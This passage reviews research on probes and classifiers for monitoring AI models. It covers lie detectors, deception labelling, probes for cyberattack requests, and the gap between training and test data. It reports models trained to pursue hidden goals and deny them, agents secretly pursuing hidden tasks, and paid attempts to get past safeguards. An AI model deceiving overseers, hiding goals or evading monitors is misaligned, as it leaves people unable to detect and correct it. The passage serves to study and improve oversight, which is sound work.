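GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the AUROC partly measures agreement with GPT-4o on what counts as high stakes. Human labels on a sample mostly matched GPT-4o's, which makes this less worrying. But McKenzie and colleagues had also discarded test items that GPT-4o classified as ambiguous, and a monitor in use has to handle such items.

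Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the same source as the test data improved the probes noticeably. The invented examples still helped when 256 of these labelled examples were available.

Google found a different gap between training and use when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text diluted the signal from a short harmful passage. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens instead did better, but generalising broadly also required varied training data. Kramár and colleagues found these failures because they deliberately made every test set differ from the training data. Their findings shaped the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

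### Who wrote the examples

A probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, but that model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the training examples. Examples are on-policy if the monitored model wrote them while behaving normally, and off-policy if they came from another writer or if the monitored model was told how to behave. Off-policy data is easier to collect, but a model's activations may differ between reading another writer's lie and producing its own.

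Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared off-policy data with data written by the monitored model, using Llama models. In each example, the assistant knows a sensitive fact and answers a question truthfully or deceptively. People or leading commercial models had written the off-policy answers in advance. The monitored model wrote both the truthful and the deceptive answers in the other set, which is not strictly on-policy because the researchers used special prompts to get the lies.

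Probes trained and tested on off-policy answers had the fewest false alarms. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on the model's own answers, false alarms rose sharply. With the 8-billion-parameter model and a threshold set to catch nearly all lies, the probe wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Training on the model's own answers largely fixed this for the 70-billion-parameter model, as long as the threshold was set to catch no more than about 90% of lies. But a probe trained that way did badly on off-policy answers.

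The damage therefore came from the mismatch, not from off-policy data itself. Fingerprint overfitting in content detectors is a similar problem, and here researchers have measured it directly. A developer who had tested the off-policy probe only on more off-policy answers would have seen the best result of all, and the probe would then have failed in use. The experiment can't show which difference between the answers mattered. The off-policy answers were shorter, so length may have contributed as much as the writer's style or the fact that the model was processing a lie it hadn't written.

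Tyagi and Heimersheim found a milder version of the problem with spam email. They started with one to ten real spam messages and had GPT-4o mini write more. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, and they interpreted this as overfitting to GPT-4o mini's style. But some of the generated messages were nearly identical, so lack of variety could be the cause instead.

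### The shortage of labelled deception

People can check labels for spam more easily than labels for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an example requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

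A model may make a false statement only by reflex. If developers train it to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it misleads Alice, but probably without planning to. The model may also be playing a part. In one widely used test, a model has to act as a secret agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts from this test, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

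Judging from behaviour, prompts can even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. A researcher who compared this answer with Gemini's usual one would label it a lie, but it might be an honest mistake.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems, such as taking labels from a model's written reasoning or training a model to hold a known false belief. They judged each useful but insufficient, because a model may not write down its intention to deceive and training may not instil the false belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) later reported further evidence that some models trained for such tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a deception detector works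 without trustworthy labels, but they do not claim that such detectors must fail.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) encountered both the labelling problem and a failure to transfer in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples by asking models a question neutrally and then again under pressure to give a different answer. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about 25% of them changed.

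Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC was 0.95 for the kinds of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. The lies were on-policy, meaning that each model generated its own, so a mismatch between the model that wrote the lies and the model being tested cannot explain the drop. A detector trained on false claims of inability in one task worked on similar claims about chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The researchers conclude that the detectors had learned to recognize particular situations.

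### A narrower target

The strongest reply so far is to stop labeling intent. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false. They mainly used statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. For example, an assistant gives a false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes. Anyone can check such a label by reading the transcript. Based on a check by Claude Fable 5, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their dataset of 163,016 transcripts are wrong.

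The probes worked on text that the monitored models wrote, even though those models had written almost none of this data. In one test, AI agents worked on an ordinary task, and some also pursued a hidden one. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. At a 1% false-positive rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

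A harder test used eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. The same denial is a lie from one model and the truth from another, so it is impossible to tell from the text alone whether a denial is true. The probes separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90 for five of the models, but only 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the other three.

These results show that off-policy training data can work if the dataset is large and varied enough. Performance was still improving at the full size of the dataset. The results seem to conflict with Hopkins and colleagues' finding that combining several kinds of lie did not help. But they fine-tuned the language model, by training a small set of added weights, instead of training a probe on its activations. They also used far fewer examples, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

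The reply does not resolve part of Smith and colleagues' objection. The agents with hidden tasks had been told to pursue them, so they may have been following instructions rather than deceiving anyone on their own initiative. The model with the AUROC of 0.63 also illustrates the labelling problem. The researchers present evidence that it did not really believe it had the hidden goal, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They may well be right, but it is hard to prove whether the probe or the label is wrong when the two conflict.

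A probe may also be little more informative than asking the model whether it had been truthful. For the models with hidden goals, the researchers compared how likely each model was to answer "yes" or "no" to that question. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

Here too, classifiers with high AUROCs can perform poorly at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate but only 18.9% at 1%. The researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's.

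### Harmful cases among the harmless examples

Sets of harmless examples can also contain harmful ones. Developers want these sets to resemble real traffic, and the easiest way to do that is to use real traffic. Kramár and colleagues include user traffic, with personal details removed, among the examples their probes should not flag. Any request in that traffic for help with a cyberattack would then be labeled harmless.

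Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Any dangerous conversations flagged in the collection would count toward that 0.1% and make the threshold too strict, just as chatbot essays in the archive made the university's threshold too strict.

This danger is an inference from the arithmetic of mislabelled data, since none of these studies measured the effect by training the same safety classifier on clean and contaminated examples. The label errors Hopkins and colleagues found show that wrong labels can be common in data about deception, but not how much harm they do. Collecting harmless examples from contractors, as Sharma and colleagues did, should reduce the problem, though contractors may not write like users.

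### Tests written by the same model

If one model writes both the training and the test scenarios, a classifier can score well by learning how that model depicts dangerous situations. Preference leakage inflates a judge's scores in a similar way. The Llama experiment measured part of this effect and found that false alarms were lowest when the training and test answers came from the same source. But the questions and background facts were the same throughout, so it did not test the effect of having one model write both sets of scenarios.

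It is still an inference that the author of a scenario affects how well a detector does on it. Hopkins and colleagues showed that a detector does much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, but they changed the situation and not the author. Measuring the author's influence would take two test sets about the same situations, one written by the model that wrote the training examples and one written by someone else.

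The most reassuring evidence available comes from tests written by people. Cunningham and colleagues tried their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to get past the safeguards, excluding anyone whose attempts were in the training data. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the best probe when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. A language model judged which attempts succeeded, using a list of expected details that was also written by a language model.
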